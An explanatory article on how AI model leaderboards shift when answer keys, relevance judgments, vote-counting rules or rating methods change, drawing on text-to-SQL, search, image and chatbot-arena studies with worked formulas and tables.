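# How fragile are model rankings to the choice of reference labels and rubrics?

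## What goes into a model ranking?

A model ranking, or leaderboard, lists AI models in order of their results on a common test. Developers cite leaderboards when they release a model, and researchers and customers use them to choose between systems. Every leaderboard compares the models' outputs with some standard, such as a stored set of correct answers or the votes of human readers, and the order can change when the standard does. For example, BIRD is a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) for systems that turn plain English questions into SQL, the language of database queries. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) checked 100 of BIRD's questions, repaired the faulty ones and ran the same 16 systems again. The system in first place dropped to seventh, and the one in seventh rose to a tie for first.

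### From one item to a rank

A benchmark consists of items. For one item in the BIRD benchmark, a model has to find which state special schools have the most enrollees in grades 1 through 12. The model receives the question and a description of the database, and writes a query. A human annotator wrote another query in advance, which serves as the item's reference label, the answer the benchmark treats as correct. The reference labels for all the items form the answer key. A program runs both queries on the database and gives the model 1 for the item if the results match and 0 otherwise.

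For this item, the annotator took "K-12", the heading of a column of enrolment figures, to mean grades 1 through 12, but K-12 includes kindergarten. The item includes this mistaken reading as background knowledge for the models, so a model that follows it gets the mark, while one that leaves kindergarten out may lose it. A wrong query can also get the mark if it happens to return the right rows. Jin and Zhu had to add records to the database for six of their 100 items to rule that out.

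A model's score is the average over all items. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write it as an average error:

R(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, n the number of items, xᵢ the i-th item and yᵢ its reference label. The metric ℓ turns a response and a label into a number. If ℓ is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, accuracy is one minus this error. The leaderboard sorts the models by score, and a model's rank is one plus the number of models above it.

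According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, such an average estimates how each model would do on new items from the same source, and therefore which of two models would do better there, if the items are a random sample, there are enough of them, and the models have not trained on them. Larger claims, such as that a field is making progress on image classification in general, need further assumptions. But the average also depends on the labels yᵢ, and adding items does not correct errors in them. If a benchmark's annotators always confuse K-12 with grades 1 through 12, enough items will give a very precise estimate of how often models agree with the mistaken labels.

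### Three kinds of leaderboard

Leaderboards differ most in where their reference labels come from. The oldest kind uses an answer key, as BIRD does. Other examples are MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval, a programming benchmark in which a set of tests serves as the key and a solution counts as correct if it passes them. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) grant that such benchmarks are cheap and easy to reproduce, but object that the questions are not open-ended, that they can leak into training data over time, and that many complex tasks have no definitive answer.

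Somebody also has to settle disagreements about the key. In the BIRD audit, two authors judged each suspect item independently, and all four authors discussed any disagreement until they reached consensus. Other teams might take a majority vote among annotators, defer to an expert, or drop the item, and these rules can produce different keys from the same opinions.

The second kind of leaderboard ranks models by votes. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Voters are not given a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for a good answer. Chiang and colleagues explain that they saw no way to hold so many different people to one grading standard,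 so they asked only which answer was better. The annotators are whoever visits the site. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9.2 million votes.

In this kind of voting, one person judges each pair of answers, so there is no disagreement among judges to resolve. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* notes that in its arena data, the same prompt almost never recurs with a different pair of models. If two voters have opposite tastes, their disagreement shows up only as opposing votes on unrelated prompts, and the statistics average it away.

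In the third kind, a judge model evaluates the answers. Two early examples, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, used OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of human readers. The builder of such a leaderboard chooses the judge, its prompt, the rubric in that prompt and the output format, such as a score out of ten or a choice between two answers. These choices make up the judge configuration, and any of them could affect the ranking.

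The three kinds also mix. In July 2026 Arena launched AutoEvals, which, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), ranks models with reward models (models trained to predict which answer people will prefer) based on the preferences of millions of its users. The labels come from a machine that learned from a particular group of voters.

### Turning votes into scores

Votes between pairs do not average into a score as directly as right and wrong answers do, because a model that met weak opponents will have won more often. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single score and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores:

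P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the scores of A and B. Software then finds the set of scores under which the recorded votes are most probable. Only differences matter, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing.

Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B are two sizes of the same Meta model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) inferred from the two models' results against shared opponents that the larger model's expected share of wins was 60.3 percent, which is 1 / (1 + e^−0.42) for a score gap of 0.42. The larger model actually won 64.7 percent of the 7,797 votes where the two met and the voter picked a winner.

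The mismatch arises because the formula assumes that leads add up. If A leads B by 0.42 and B leads C by 0.42, then A must lead C by 0.84 and win about 70 percent of the time, even if A and C have never been compared. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of one model were consistently more decisive than the formula predicts, by a factor of 1.37, perhaps because such versions differ in only a few details and those details decide the vote. Correcting for this improved the predicted odds but barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

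The formula has no place for ties, so whoever builds the ranking must decide how to count them. According to Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Arena counts a tie as one win and one loss and counts every decisive vote twice. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which ranks coding agents by the browser games they build, uses an equivalent method, giving each side half a win for a tie or a "both bad" vote. It discards skipped comparisons. Another option is to drop ties. Arena publishes its text leaderboard both ways, and in the mid-November 2026 versions the choice made little difference near the top. The first eight models kept their places, and the model ranked 11th with ties counted was 9th without them. About a quarter of that model's votes were ties.

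Other choices made in turning votes into ranks have had more visible effects. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Chatbot Arena, began adjusting for the length and formatting of answers because voters may favour long replies that have headings and bullet points, regardless of content. With the adjustment on, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third. In October 2026 Arena changed its score for how reliably AI agents use the command line, so that a session without failures counts in a model's favour. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that many models shifted.

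A model ranking also depends on the choice of rating method. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) found that Glicko tended to give the most consistent rankings when some models had many more comparisons than others. Elo depended heavily on its settings, and Bradley–Terry could be accurate, but only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. The ranking code that Arena published under its earlier name, LMArena, includes a reweighting step meant to treat models with fewer votes fairly. Arena's policy, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to collect at least 1,000 votes before listing a model.

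These choices matter most where scores are close, as they usually are at the top. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model. Arena's points are modeled on chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a 7-point lead means that the first model should win about 51 percent of its meetings with the second. Arena therefore prints a range of possible ranks beside each model's single rank. Huang and colleagues showed on earlier data that removing 0.003 percent of the votes could change which model came first.

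### Measuring how far two orders agree

To test whether a ranking is fragile, one changes the labels or the rubric, ranks the models again and compares the two orders. Most studies summarise the comparison in one number. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of models and asks whether both rankings put the pair the same way round. With C pairs in the same order, D pairs in opposite orders and n models,

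tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

so identical rankings score 1 and exactly reversed rankings −1. Tied models need a slightly different denominator. Spearman's correlation works from the distance each model moves. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and there are no ties,

Spearman = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

It also runs from −1 to 1, but the squaring makes one long move count for more than several short ones.

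Suppose five models are ranked A, B, C, D, E, which makes ten pairs. If new labels swap two neighbours, nine pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The table shows two examples of this case and two larger changes.

| New order | Reversed pairs | Kendall's tau | Spearman | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C E D | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | A |
| B A C D E | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | B |
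| A C B E D | 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | A |
| B C A D E | 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | B |

A swap at the bottom and a swap at the top give the same tau, although only the swap at the top changes the winner. The third order keeps A in first place but has a lower tau than the second order. Neither coefficient gives extra weight to the top of the list, which is the part most readers care about.

The problem grows with the number of models. Arena's 427 models form 90,951 pairs, so swapping the top two would still leave tau at 0.99998. If a study reports a tau of 0.95 over a long list, with many old and weak models that nobody would confuse with the leaders, it may be right that the ranking as a whole is stable. But a reader who wants to know which model is best also needs to know whether first place changed and how much the order within the top five or ten changed.

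### Scores, items and order

Discussions of label quality often conflate changes in scores, disagreements about individual items, and changes in model rankings. Any of these can be large while another is small.

Scores can change without changing the ranking. When Arena drops ties, its top eight models each gain between 18 and 25 points and keep their positions. An answer key that is too strict might likewise lower every model's score by ten points and leave the ranking unchanged, but the scores would understate how often the models are right.

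Two answer keys can disagree on many items and still give a model nearly the same score, because the marks it gains and loses cancel. If the keys differ on 20 of 100 items, and a model gains ten marks and loses ten when one key replaces the other, its score stays the same. The BIRD corrections cancelled in part. For the average system, 16.4 items went from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, so the score rose by about 8 points although the verdict changed on about a quarter of the items.

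Whether a correction changes the order of two models depends on how much it changes each model's score. If A has 70 points and B has 68, a correction that gives both 8 more leaves A ahead. A correction that gives A 5 and B 8 puts B ahead, 76 to 75, even though it alters fewer marks. The order reverses when the lower model's gain exceeds the higher model's by more than the original gap, so a model can fall in the ranking while its own score improves. GSR, one of the 16 systems in the BIRD study, scored 3 percent higher after the corrections but fell from fourth place to 13th, because the other systems that improved gained 21 percent on average.

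## Why do rankings often survive noisy labels, and when do they fail to?

Much of the evidence that a ranking can survive bad labels comes from information retrieval, the field that builds and tests search systems. A test has a collection of documents, a list of search topics, and an assessor's judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. These judgments are the reference labels, and assessors often disagree about them. In *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, Harter (1996) pointed out that researchers knew about the disagreement but had hardly studied how it affected the measured performance of systems.

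### Search systems mostly keep their order

Ellen Voorhees ran the best-known test of this at NIST, the US standards institute, which organises the TREC search competitions. In the fourth competition, each topic's author judged the documents first. Two other assessors then rejudged a sample of up to 200 documents that the author had judged relevant and up to 200 that the author had judged irrelevant. NIST used 14 assessors in total.

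One measure of agreement between two assessors is overlap, the number of documents both called relevant divided by the number at least one did. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) reanalysed the same data and reported that the overlap with the author's verdicts in Voorhees's sample was 0.421 for one set of alternative assessors and 0.494 for the other.

Each of 48 topics had three sets of judgments, so choosing one assessor per topic gives 3⁴⁸ possible answer keys. Voorhees ranked the competing systems under different answer keys and compared the rankings. NIST reports that the mean Kendall's tau between them was 0.938, which means that about 3 percent of system pairs changed order. The result was similar with other queries, performance measures and kinds of assessor, and when a group's opinion replaced one person's. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments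 and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, concluded that comparisons between systems are stable even when the labels differ substantially.

In the lecture slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees grants that relevance is highly subjective and that a system's absolute score changes with the assessor. But test collections are meant to compare systems, so differences between assessors matter only if they change the systems' relative scores.

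This evidence is limited because the second assessors reread almost all the documents that the topic author had accepted but only about 14 percent of those the topic author had rejected. Voorhees's rankings could not reflect disagreements about documents that nobody reread. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* estimates that the overlap across all the documents was only 0.295 and 0.350. The same paper mentions a simulation by Carterette and Soboroff (2010) in which conservative assessors left the order of systems stable and liberal ones disrupted it. A likely reason is that relevant documents are rare. If 8 documents in 100 are relevant, an assessor who wrongly rejects a tenth of them loses about one, while an assessor who wrongly accepts a tenth of the other 92 adds about nine, so more than half of the "relevant" labels are wrong.

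In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a 2019 TREC collection with short passages, four grades of relevance and no description of what the searcher wanted. Eight retrieval researchers rejudged 43 topics, with two researchers per topic. For the query "is cdg airport in main paris", both wanted a distance or a travel time, but one also gave some credit to passages that only placed the airport near Paris, while the other rejected most of the passages.

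Overlap with the original labels was between 0.11 and 0.19 on the four grades, and between 0.45 and 0.48 when Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to relevant or not. The mean tau was 0.879 with the new annotators alone and 0.897 when the keys also drew on the original labels. Retrieval researchers often treat two rankings as equivalent if tau is at least 0.9, and both means fall just short of that. Between 5 and 6 percent of pairs changed places, somewhat more than in Voorhees's experiment.

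### Image classifiers keep their order on new data

Machine learning researchers make a similar argument about datasets. Much of their evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that was used to compare image-recognition models through the 2010s. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set using the original procedure. Models did 11 to 14 percent worse on it, but their ranking remained intact, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka. In another study, 16 ImageNet models kept almost exactly the same order on other image-classification tasks.

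Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt (2026) trained models from scratch on ImageNot, an alternative dataset to ImageNet. They found that six learning algorithms that had each raised the state of the art on ImageNet brought similar gains on ImageNot, although absolute scores differed considerably. As Freiesleben and Zezulka present the argument, a stable order is enough to justify using a benchmark to track engineering progress. A developer who wants to know which method is better does not need the accuracy figure to carry over.

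This is good evidence for large differences between methods, but weaker evidence for models that are a point apart. The best error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.57 percent in 2015, and the algorithms behind successive stages of such a fall are easy to tell apart. Freiesleben and Zezulka also report that the gains from one model to the next shrank when experts allowed several correct labels per image. Testing on new photographs also differs from testing with new labels, because if two datasets share a labelling convention, such as giving one label to a picture with several objects, a model that exploits it will do well on both.

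### When wrong keys reverse two models

Whether wrong labels change an order depends on how each model behaves on the items that have them. Suppose that a share e of a benchmark's keys is wrong. Let a be a model's accuracy on the correctly keyed items, and let g be the rate at which it gives the wrong keyed answer on the rest. The leaderboard then shows

observed accuracy = (1 − e)a + e·g

The second term is credit for mistakes that match the key's mistakes. If model A has a₁ and g₁, and model B has a₂ and g₂, A's observed lead is

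(1 − e)(a₁ − a₂) + e(g₁ − g₂)

If both models give the wrong keyed answer equally often, the second part is zero. The lead shrinks by the factor 1 − e, and the order stays the same. If A is the better model, B overtakes it only when

g₂ − g₁ > ((1 − e)/e)(a₁ − a₂)

The table works this out for a benchmark with a tenth of its keys wrong.

| Model | Accuracy on correct keys (a) | Rate of giving the wrong keyed answer (g) | Observed accuracy |
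|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.748 |
| B, with the same g as A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.730 |
| B, with a higher g | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.755 |

In the first comparison, A's lead shrinks from 2 points to 1.8. In the second, B comes out 0.7 points ahead, even though A is better on every kind of item with a correct key. The ranking reverses when the difference in g exceeds 0.18, and here it is 0.25. If only 3 percent of keys were wrong, reversing the same 2-point lead would take a difference of about 0.65, which is hard to imagine between two good models.

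Random errors in the answer key do little harm to a ranking. Suppose a fraction e of four-option questions have a randomly chosen wrong option marked as correct, each model is as accurate on these questions as on the rest, and its wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options. On a mislabeled question, a model with true accuracy a picks the option marked as correct at the rate (1 − a)/3, so its observed accuracy over all questions is (1 − e)a + e(1 − a)/3. The gap between any two models is therefore multiplied by 1 − 4e/3. With 30 percent of the keys wrong, every gap falls to 60 percent of its true size, but the expected order stays the same. The expected order reverses only when more than three quarters of the keys are wrong.

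Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because a model can learn them. For example, a model trained on other work by the annotator who misread "K-12" can pick up the same misreading, and a model that has seen a leaked answer key can reproduce its errors. In both cases, g rises only for some models.

The retrieval studies contain signs of this. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on the same collection have fitted newer systems to one set of assessors' opinions. In their experiment, many keyword-matching systems hardly changed rank when the labels changed. The rankings of systems that use large language models, or that learned from them, varied most. Some systems based on GPT-4o fell significantly when reordering keyword search results, although Parry and colleagues attribute this mostly to such models' sensitivity to the order in which they receive the passages.

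*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* gives a second sign, from two simulations of assessors. In one, the chance of a changed verdict depended only on whether the document was relevant. In the other, it also depended on how highly the search systems had ranked the document. The second simulation predicted the systems' scores under a real second assessor much better, but it produced less stable rankings. The paper suggests that errors tied to the systems' own rankings may reinforce similar systems.

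### The mislabelled images in ImageNet

An older study of image classifiers provides real numbers for the formula. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports a search for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm compared each label with a trained model's predictions and flagged likely mistakes. Five crowdworkers then judged whether each flagged item sent to them matched the given label, the model's proposed label, both or neither. They confirmed about half of the flags.

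Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of 3.3 percent of test-set labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15 percent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10 percent for QuickDraw, a set of doodles. These are minimums, because crowdworkers reviewed only flagged items. When experts also reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet pictures, the estimate for that test set rose from 6 percent to nearly 20 percent.

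Northcutt and colleagues then scored 34 ImageNet models with the corrected labels, leaving out pictures for which the crowdworkers had not agreed on a single label. The models' ranking was largely unchanged. But it changed drastically when they scored the models only on the 1,428 pictures for which the crowdworkers had agreed on a new label. The table shows five of the 34 models. PyTorch and Keras are software libraries that distribute trained models.

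| Model | Matches with original labels | Rank | Matches with corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 1 | 66.3% | 29 |
| Xception | 17.7% | 2 | 68.3% | 24 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14.9% | 9 | 66.8% | 28 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 13.5% | 20 | 73.7% | 2 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 34 | 82.4% | 1 |

NASNet, a large network, matched incorrect original labels three times as often as ResNet-18, a small one. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks may be better at learning the systematic mistakes of ImageNet's annotators, or that developers may have chosen the designs of newer networks by their scores on the faulty labels.

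The 1,428 pictures make up 2.9 percent of the remaining test set, so correcting their labels adds 0.029 × (82.4 − 6.5), or about 2.2 points, to ResNet-18's overall accuracy and about 1.4 points to NASNet's. This narrows the gap between them by 0.9 points. NASNet stayed ahead because its lead was larger than that, but two networks half a point apart could have swapped ranks.

The ranks on the corrected pictures are not a reliable measure of quality. A ResNet-50 network flagged the pictures and proposed the new labels, and the group includes only pictures for which crowdworkers accepted the proposal. That may favour models that tend to agree with the proposer. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design but rank 2nd and 28th, and the 12 best models all come from PyTorch, so something other than network size must affect the ranks. Experts who looked at the same flagged pictures accepted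 17.7 percent of the proposed labels, compared with 24.7 percent for the crowdworkers. The difference in g is less open to this objection than the ranks are, but the choice of pictures may have affected it too.

### The size of the lead against the size of the change

The wrong-key formula compares expected scores. In practice a second group of annotators would also differ from the first in unpredictable ways, and so a close pair can swap by chance. Let Δ be A's lead under the first set of labels. Suppose that the change to a second set takes μ points off this lead on average, with a standard deviation of s across the label sets that equally competent annotators might have produced. The models swap if the loss is greater than Δ. If the losses roughly follow a normal distribution,

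P(swap) = Φ((μ − Δ)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. When neither model benefits on average, μ is zero and only the ratio of Δ to s matters. A lead half as large as s reverses in 31 percent of cases, a lead equal to s in 16 percent, and a lead twice as large in about 2 percent.

The spread s concerns the difference between two scores, and it can be small even if both scores move a lot. If each model's score has a standard deviation of σ and the correlation between their movements is ρ, then

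s = σ√(2(1 − ρ))

Suppose σ is 2 points and A leads by 1 point. If the scores move independently, s is 2.8 points and the chance of a swap is 36 percent. If their correlation is 0.9, s falls to 0.9 points and the chance of a swap falls to 13 percent. Differences in how strict assessors are move all systems' scores in the same direction, which probably explains much of the stability that Voorhees found.

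The number of items also matters. Let q be the share of items on which the new label moves the comparison by one mark, and assume these moves are independent and equally likely to favour either model. Then s is √(q/n) for a test of n items. If q is 5 percent, s is 0.7 points on a 1,000-item test and 0.2 points on a 10,000-item test. A 1-point lead would reverse about 8 percent of the time on the shorter test and almost never on the longer one.

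But adding items does not reduce μ, the part of A's lead that comes from matching the annotators' habitual mistakes. On a very large test, chance hardly matters, so the order changes if μ is greater than Δ and stays the same if μ is smaller.

Parry and colleagues measured swaps directly by drawing 10,000 combinations of their annotators' labels and counting how often each pair of systems changed order. Some pairs swapped often despite a large difference in average score, mostly those in which one system used a large language model and the other a smaller neural network. Anyone judging by the size of the lead alone would have considered these rankings safe. A change of labels affects the scores of different kinds of systems differently, so their scores are less correlated and s is larger.

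### Why long, tight leaderboards are more exposed

Adding models to a leaderboard usually narrows the gaps between neighbours, while the effect of a change in labels stays the same. In a simple example, models are spaced evenly over 15 points, s is 1 point for every pair, and the label change gives no model an average advantage. With 10 models, neighbours are 1.7 points apart, and on average fewer than one of the 45 pairs reverses. With 125 models, neighbours are 0.12 points apart, and on average about 360 of the 7,750 pairs reverse, including about 56 of the 124 neighbouring pairs.

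Kendall's tau would be about 0.98 for the short list and 0.91 for the long one, and both meet the usual standard for equivalent rankings. But in the long list, eight models score within a point of the leader, and any of them could come first under another set of labels.

Kovatchev and Lease (2024), in *Benchmark Transparency*, split each of two benchmarks into ten slices by how much the annotators had disagreed on the items, then ranked the models on each slice. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test with 125 models whose scores ran from 77 to 92, nine of the ten rankings differed significantly from what random slices would give. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, only one of the ten rankings did, although the models' scores varied slightly more between slices than on SQuAD. Kovatchev and Lease suggest that the MNLI order was more stable because they tested only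 10 models on it.

That comparison is only suggestive. The two benchmarks differ in many ways besides the number of models, and a statistical test can detect smaller changes in a longer list of models. When Kovatchev and Lease sorted the items by difficulty instead, seven of the ten rankings changed significantly on both benchmarks. The slices also held different items, so the experiment did not show how relabeling the same items would affect the rankings.

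### How large a lead is safe?

If no items are dropped, correcting wrong labels cannot reverse a lead of more than twice the error rate. Each correction changes the gap between two models by at most two marks, which happens when one model matched the old label and the other matches the new one. At the 3.3 percent average error rate that Northcutt and colleagues found, corrections could not reverse a lead of more than 6.6 percentage points. The actual shift is usually much smaller. For NASNet and ResNet-18, it was 0.9 points, while the limit for the 1,428 pictures was 5.9.

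For smaller leads, the label error rate alone is not enough to tell which model is better. A benchmark with 10 percent random errors can rank two models more reliably than one with 3 percent systematic errors that one of the models has learned. A high tau from another study is not enough either if that study compared systems that were further apart in performance or more alike in how they worked.

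Relabelling a random sample of items and scoring both models with the old and new labels estimates μ directly, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If relabelling changes the score difference between the models by one mark on 5 percent of items, the standard error is about 1.1 points with 400 relabelled items and 0.5 points with 2,000. Relabelling 400 items could therefore reveal that a 5-point lead is due to mistakes in the key, but it could not show that a 1-point lead is real.

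## Do corrected answer keys change the order of models?

Several teams have corrected a benchmark's answer key and rescored the same models. The new ranking was largely unrelated to the old one on two benchmarks, while on others only models ranked close together swapped places. The most detailed case is the audit of BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark.

### The text-to-SQL audit

Jin and Zhu first measured how many items were faulty in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, and in Spider 2.0-Snow, a text-to-SQL benchmark with longer and more complex queries. An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 ran test queries on the database for each item and reported any errors it suspected. Human experts checked the flagged items, upheld 83 percent of the flags on BIRD, and looked for the same mistakes elsewhere. They combined their BIRD results with 161 faulty items from an earlier audit, many of which they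 had also found, and counted 263 faulty items out of 498 (52.8 percent). In Spider 2.0-Snow, they found faults in 76 of the 121 items with public reference queries (62.8 percent).

An item counted as faulty if its reference query did not fit the question, the data or the relevant domain knowledge, or if the question had more than one reasonable reading. The most common fault was a misunderstanding of the database, which occurred in 58 percent of the faulty items. In one database, for example, an event can have several rows in the budget table, but the annotators' queries did not add them up.

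The share of wrong reference queries is lower than these rates suggest. Zhu and Choi (2026) report in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* that the corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev has new reference queries for 26.5 percent of its items. The other corrections were to questions and background knowledge. In *MCI-SQL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) separately checked BIRD's full development set and corrected 412 of its 1,534 items, or 27 percent.

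The 100 items in the ranking test were a random sample of the development set, and Jin and Zhu corrected 48 of them. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 pieces of background knowledge, and some items needed several repairs. They tested every open-source system on the BIRD leaderboard that they could reproduce, 16 in all, and the table shows six of them. The last column comes from a separate test in which people repaired only the reference queries.

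| System | Original score (rank) | All corrections | Only reference queries corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73 (1) | 71 (7) | 69 (13) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71 (2) | 69 (11) | 71 (7) |
| GSR | 66 (4) | 68 (13) | 75 (3) |
| GenaSQL | 64 (6) | 81 (1) | 75 (3) |
| CHESS | 62 (7) | 81 (1) | 80 (1) |
| MAC-SQL | 58 (14) | 75 (5) | 70 (10) |

With all corrections applied, systems moved by five places on average and by nine at most. The Spearman correlation between the original and corrected rankings was 0.32. Based on the published scores, 42 of the 120 pairs of systems (35 percent) switched order, compared with about 3 percent in Voorhees's experiment with search systems.

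CHESS rose largely because some of its correct queries had been marked wrong under the original key. On 12 items, it gained a mark when only the reference query was corrected, and on 11 of those, the query it had written for the uncorrected test already matched the new key. In five of the 12, the annotators had left out DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that stops a count from including the same thing twice. SFT CodeS-15B, a smaller model fine-tuned to write SQL, had also left it out on two of those five items, and lost both marks when the key was corrected. The wrong-key formula counts shared mistakes like these as undeserved credit.

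Fine-tuned systems may be especially likely to share the annotators' mistakes. The four fine-tuned systems in the study gained an average of 2 points from the corrections, while the other 12 systems gained 10. Zhu and Choi had experts check 2,500 BIRD training items and found errors in 61 percent of them. A model trained on the corrected items scored 11 to 16 percent higher on corrected tests than the same model trained on the original data.

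Another possible explanation is that the new keys are biased towards the way OpenAI's models write queries, because the experts worked from reports by an OpenAI model. The ten systems that used OpenAI's GPT-4o gained 11 points on average, and the other six gained 3. All four fine-tuned systems are among those six, so these results cannot separate the two explanations.

### How much of the BIRD result is chance?

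The test has only 100 items. If two systems get different marks on 25 of them, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 5 points. Ten of the 16 systems scored within 6 points of each other before the corrections, and eight scored between 68 and 71 afterward. GSR fell to 13th place but was only 3 points behind the system in seventh, so its exact rank means little.

However, the small sample does not explain the whole reshuffle. With the original keys, the order on the 100 items correlated at 0.85 with the order on the full development set. That comparison includes the effects of using a small sample, rerunning the systems and, for several systems, changing the underlying model. Together, these changed the order much less than the corrections did.

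With only 16 systems, the 95 percent interval for the correlation of 0.32 runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so another set of systems could have given a noticeably higher correlation. The largest swings between pairs of systems also need some caution. CHESS went from 11 points behind Contextual-SQL to 10 points ahead, a change of 21 points with a standard error of roughly 7. That would be convincing if the two systems had been chosen in advance, but it is less convincing for one of the most extreme pairs out of 120.

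A system's score can also change between runs because its answers vary. CHESS gained 22 points on the corrected items but only 19 overall, so it lost 3 on the uncorrected items. SFT CodeS-15B's score on the uncorrected items did not change, and the average change across the 16 systems was about −0.3. A 3-point change could move a system several places in the middle of this table, but it could not have moved CHESS from seventh to first.

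Rewritten questions are a more serious complication because they give the systems a different test. The last column of the table removes this effect by changing only the reference queries. CHESS still comes first, and Contextual-SQL falls further, to 13th. The correlation with the original order, calculated from the published scores, is 0.39, only slightly higher than 0.32, so correcting the answer keys alone was enough to reorder the leaderboard.

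But rewriting the questions did affect which systems benefited. GSR ranks third with the original questions and 13th with the rewritten ones, while MAC-SQL rises from tenth to fifth. The correlation between the two corrected orders is only 0.59. Zhu and Choi treat the two versions as tests of different abilities, since one measures accuracy on clean questions and the other how well a system copes with misleading ones. Someone choosing a system has to decide which ability matters more.

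### Yes-or-no questions with one-sided errors

POPE tests whether models that read images report objects that are not there. Each question is whether a photograph contains a given object, such as a car, and the answer keys come from MSCOCO, an older collection of annotated photographs. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 photographs by consensus. Of the original "yes" labels, 9.3 percent were wrong and another 13.8 percent were ambiguous, for example because a teddy bear might or might not count as a bear. Of the "no" labels, 1.7 percent were wrong and 4.3 percent were ambiguous.

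POPE ranks models by F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of the objects present that it finds). Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong keys, dropped the ambiguous items and rescored 17 models. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from 12th to second. The published ranks give a Spearman's correlation of almost exactly zero between the original and corrected rankings.

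The smaller InternVL model answered yes to 54 percent of the questions and the larger one to 44 percent. When the key wrongly lists an object, a model that answers yes is marked correct and one that answers no is marked as missing the object, so these errors favor models that say yes more often. The larger model missed 254 of 1,500 objects under the original keys and 78 of about 1,180 under the corrected ones.

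The rankings by precision and by recall stayed roughly the same. The wrong keys had mainly changed how much the benchmark favored models that answer "yes" readily over those that do so less often, which was enough to reorder models whose F1 scores all lay within 4.4 points. Part of the change probably comes from dropping the ambiguous items, most of which also had "yes" as their key.

### Removing flawed questions

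Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, removed flawed items instead of correcting them. They used judge models to look for three kinds of flaw in 12 multiple-choice benchmarks:

- contamination, meaning that the question appears online;
- shortcuts, meaning that a model can pick the right option without seeing the question;
- writing errors, meaning violations of 19 rules that educators use for exam questions.

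Ten models were ranked on all the items, on the items without a given flaw, and on random selections of the same size. Removing contaminated items or items with shortcuts did not change the order. Removing items with two or more writing errors moved models by up to two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Spearman's correlation with the full ranking was 0.93, compared with 0.99 for random removal, so having fewer items does not explain the whole change.

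This is only indirect evidence about wrong answer keys, because a badly written question can still have the right answer marked. Removing these questions also changed the mix of benchmarks, which may explain some of the movement. Every question sampled from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, broke at least two writing rules, so the filtered test contained no HellaSwag questions.

Revising a benchmark can also add errors. MMLU-Pro is a harder revision of MMLU with extra wrong options written by language models. Balepur and colleagues' judges found that the share of questions with a correct answer among the supposedly wrong options rose from 10 to 22 percent. Jin and Zhu found new errors in six items after the Spider 2.0 team rewrote 71 questions to make them clearer. A model ranking based on a revised key may therefore still be wrong.

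### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong keys

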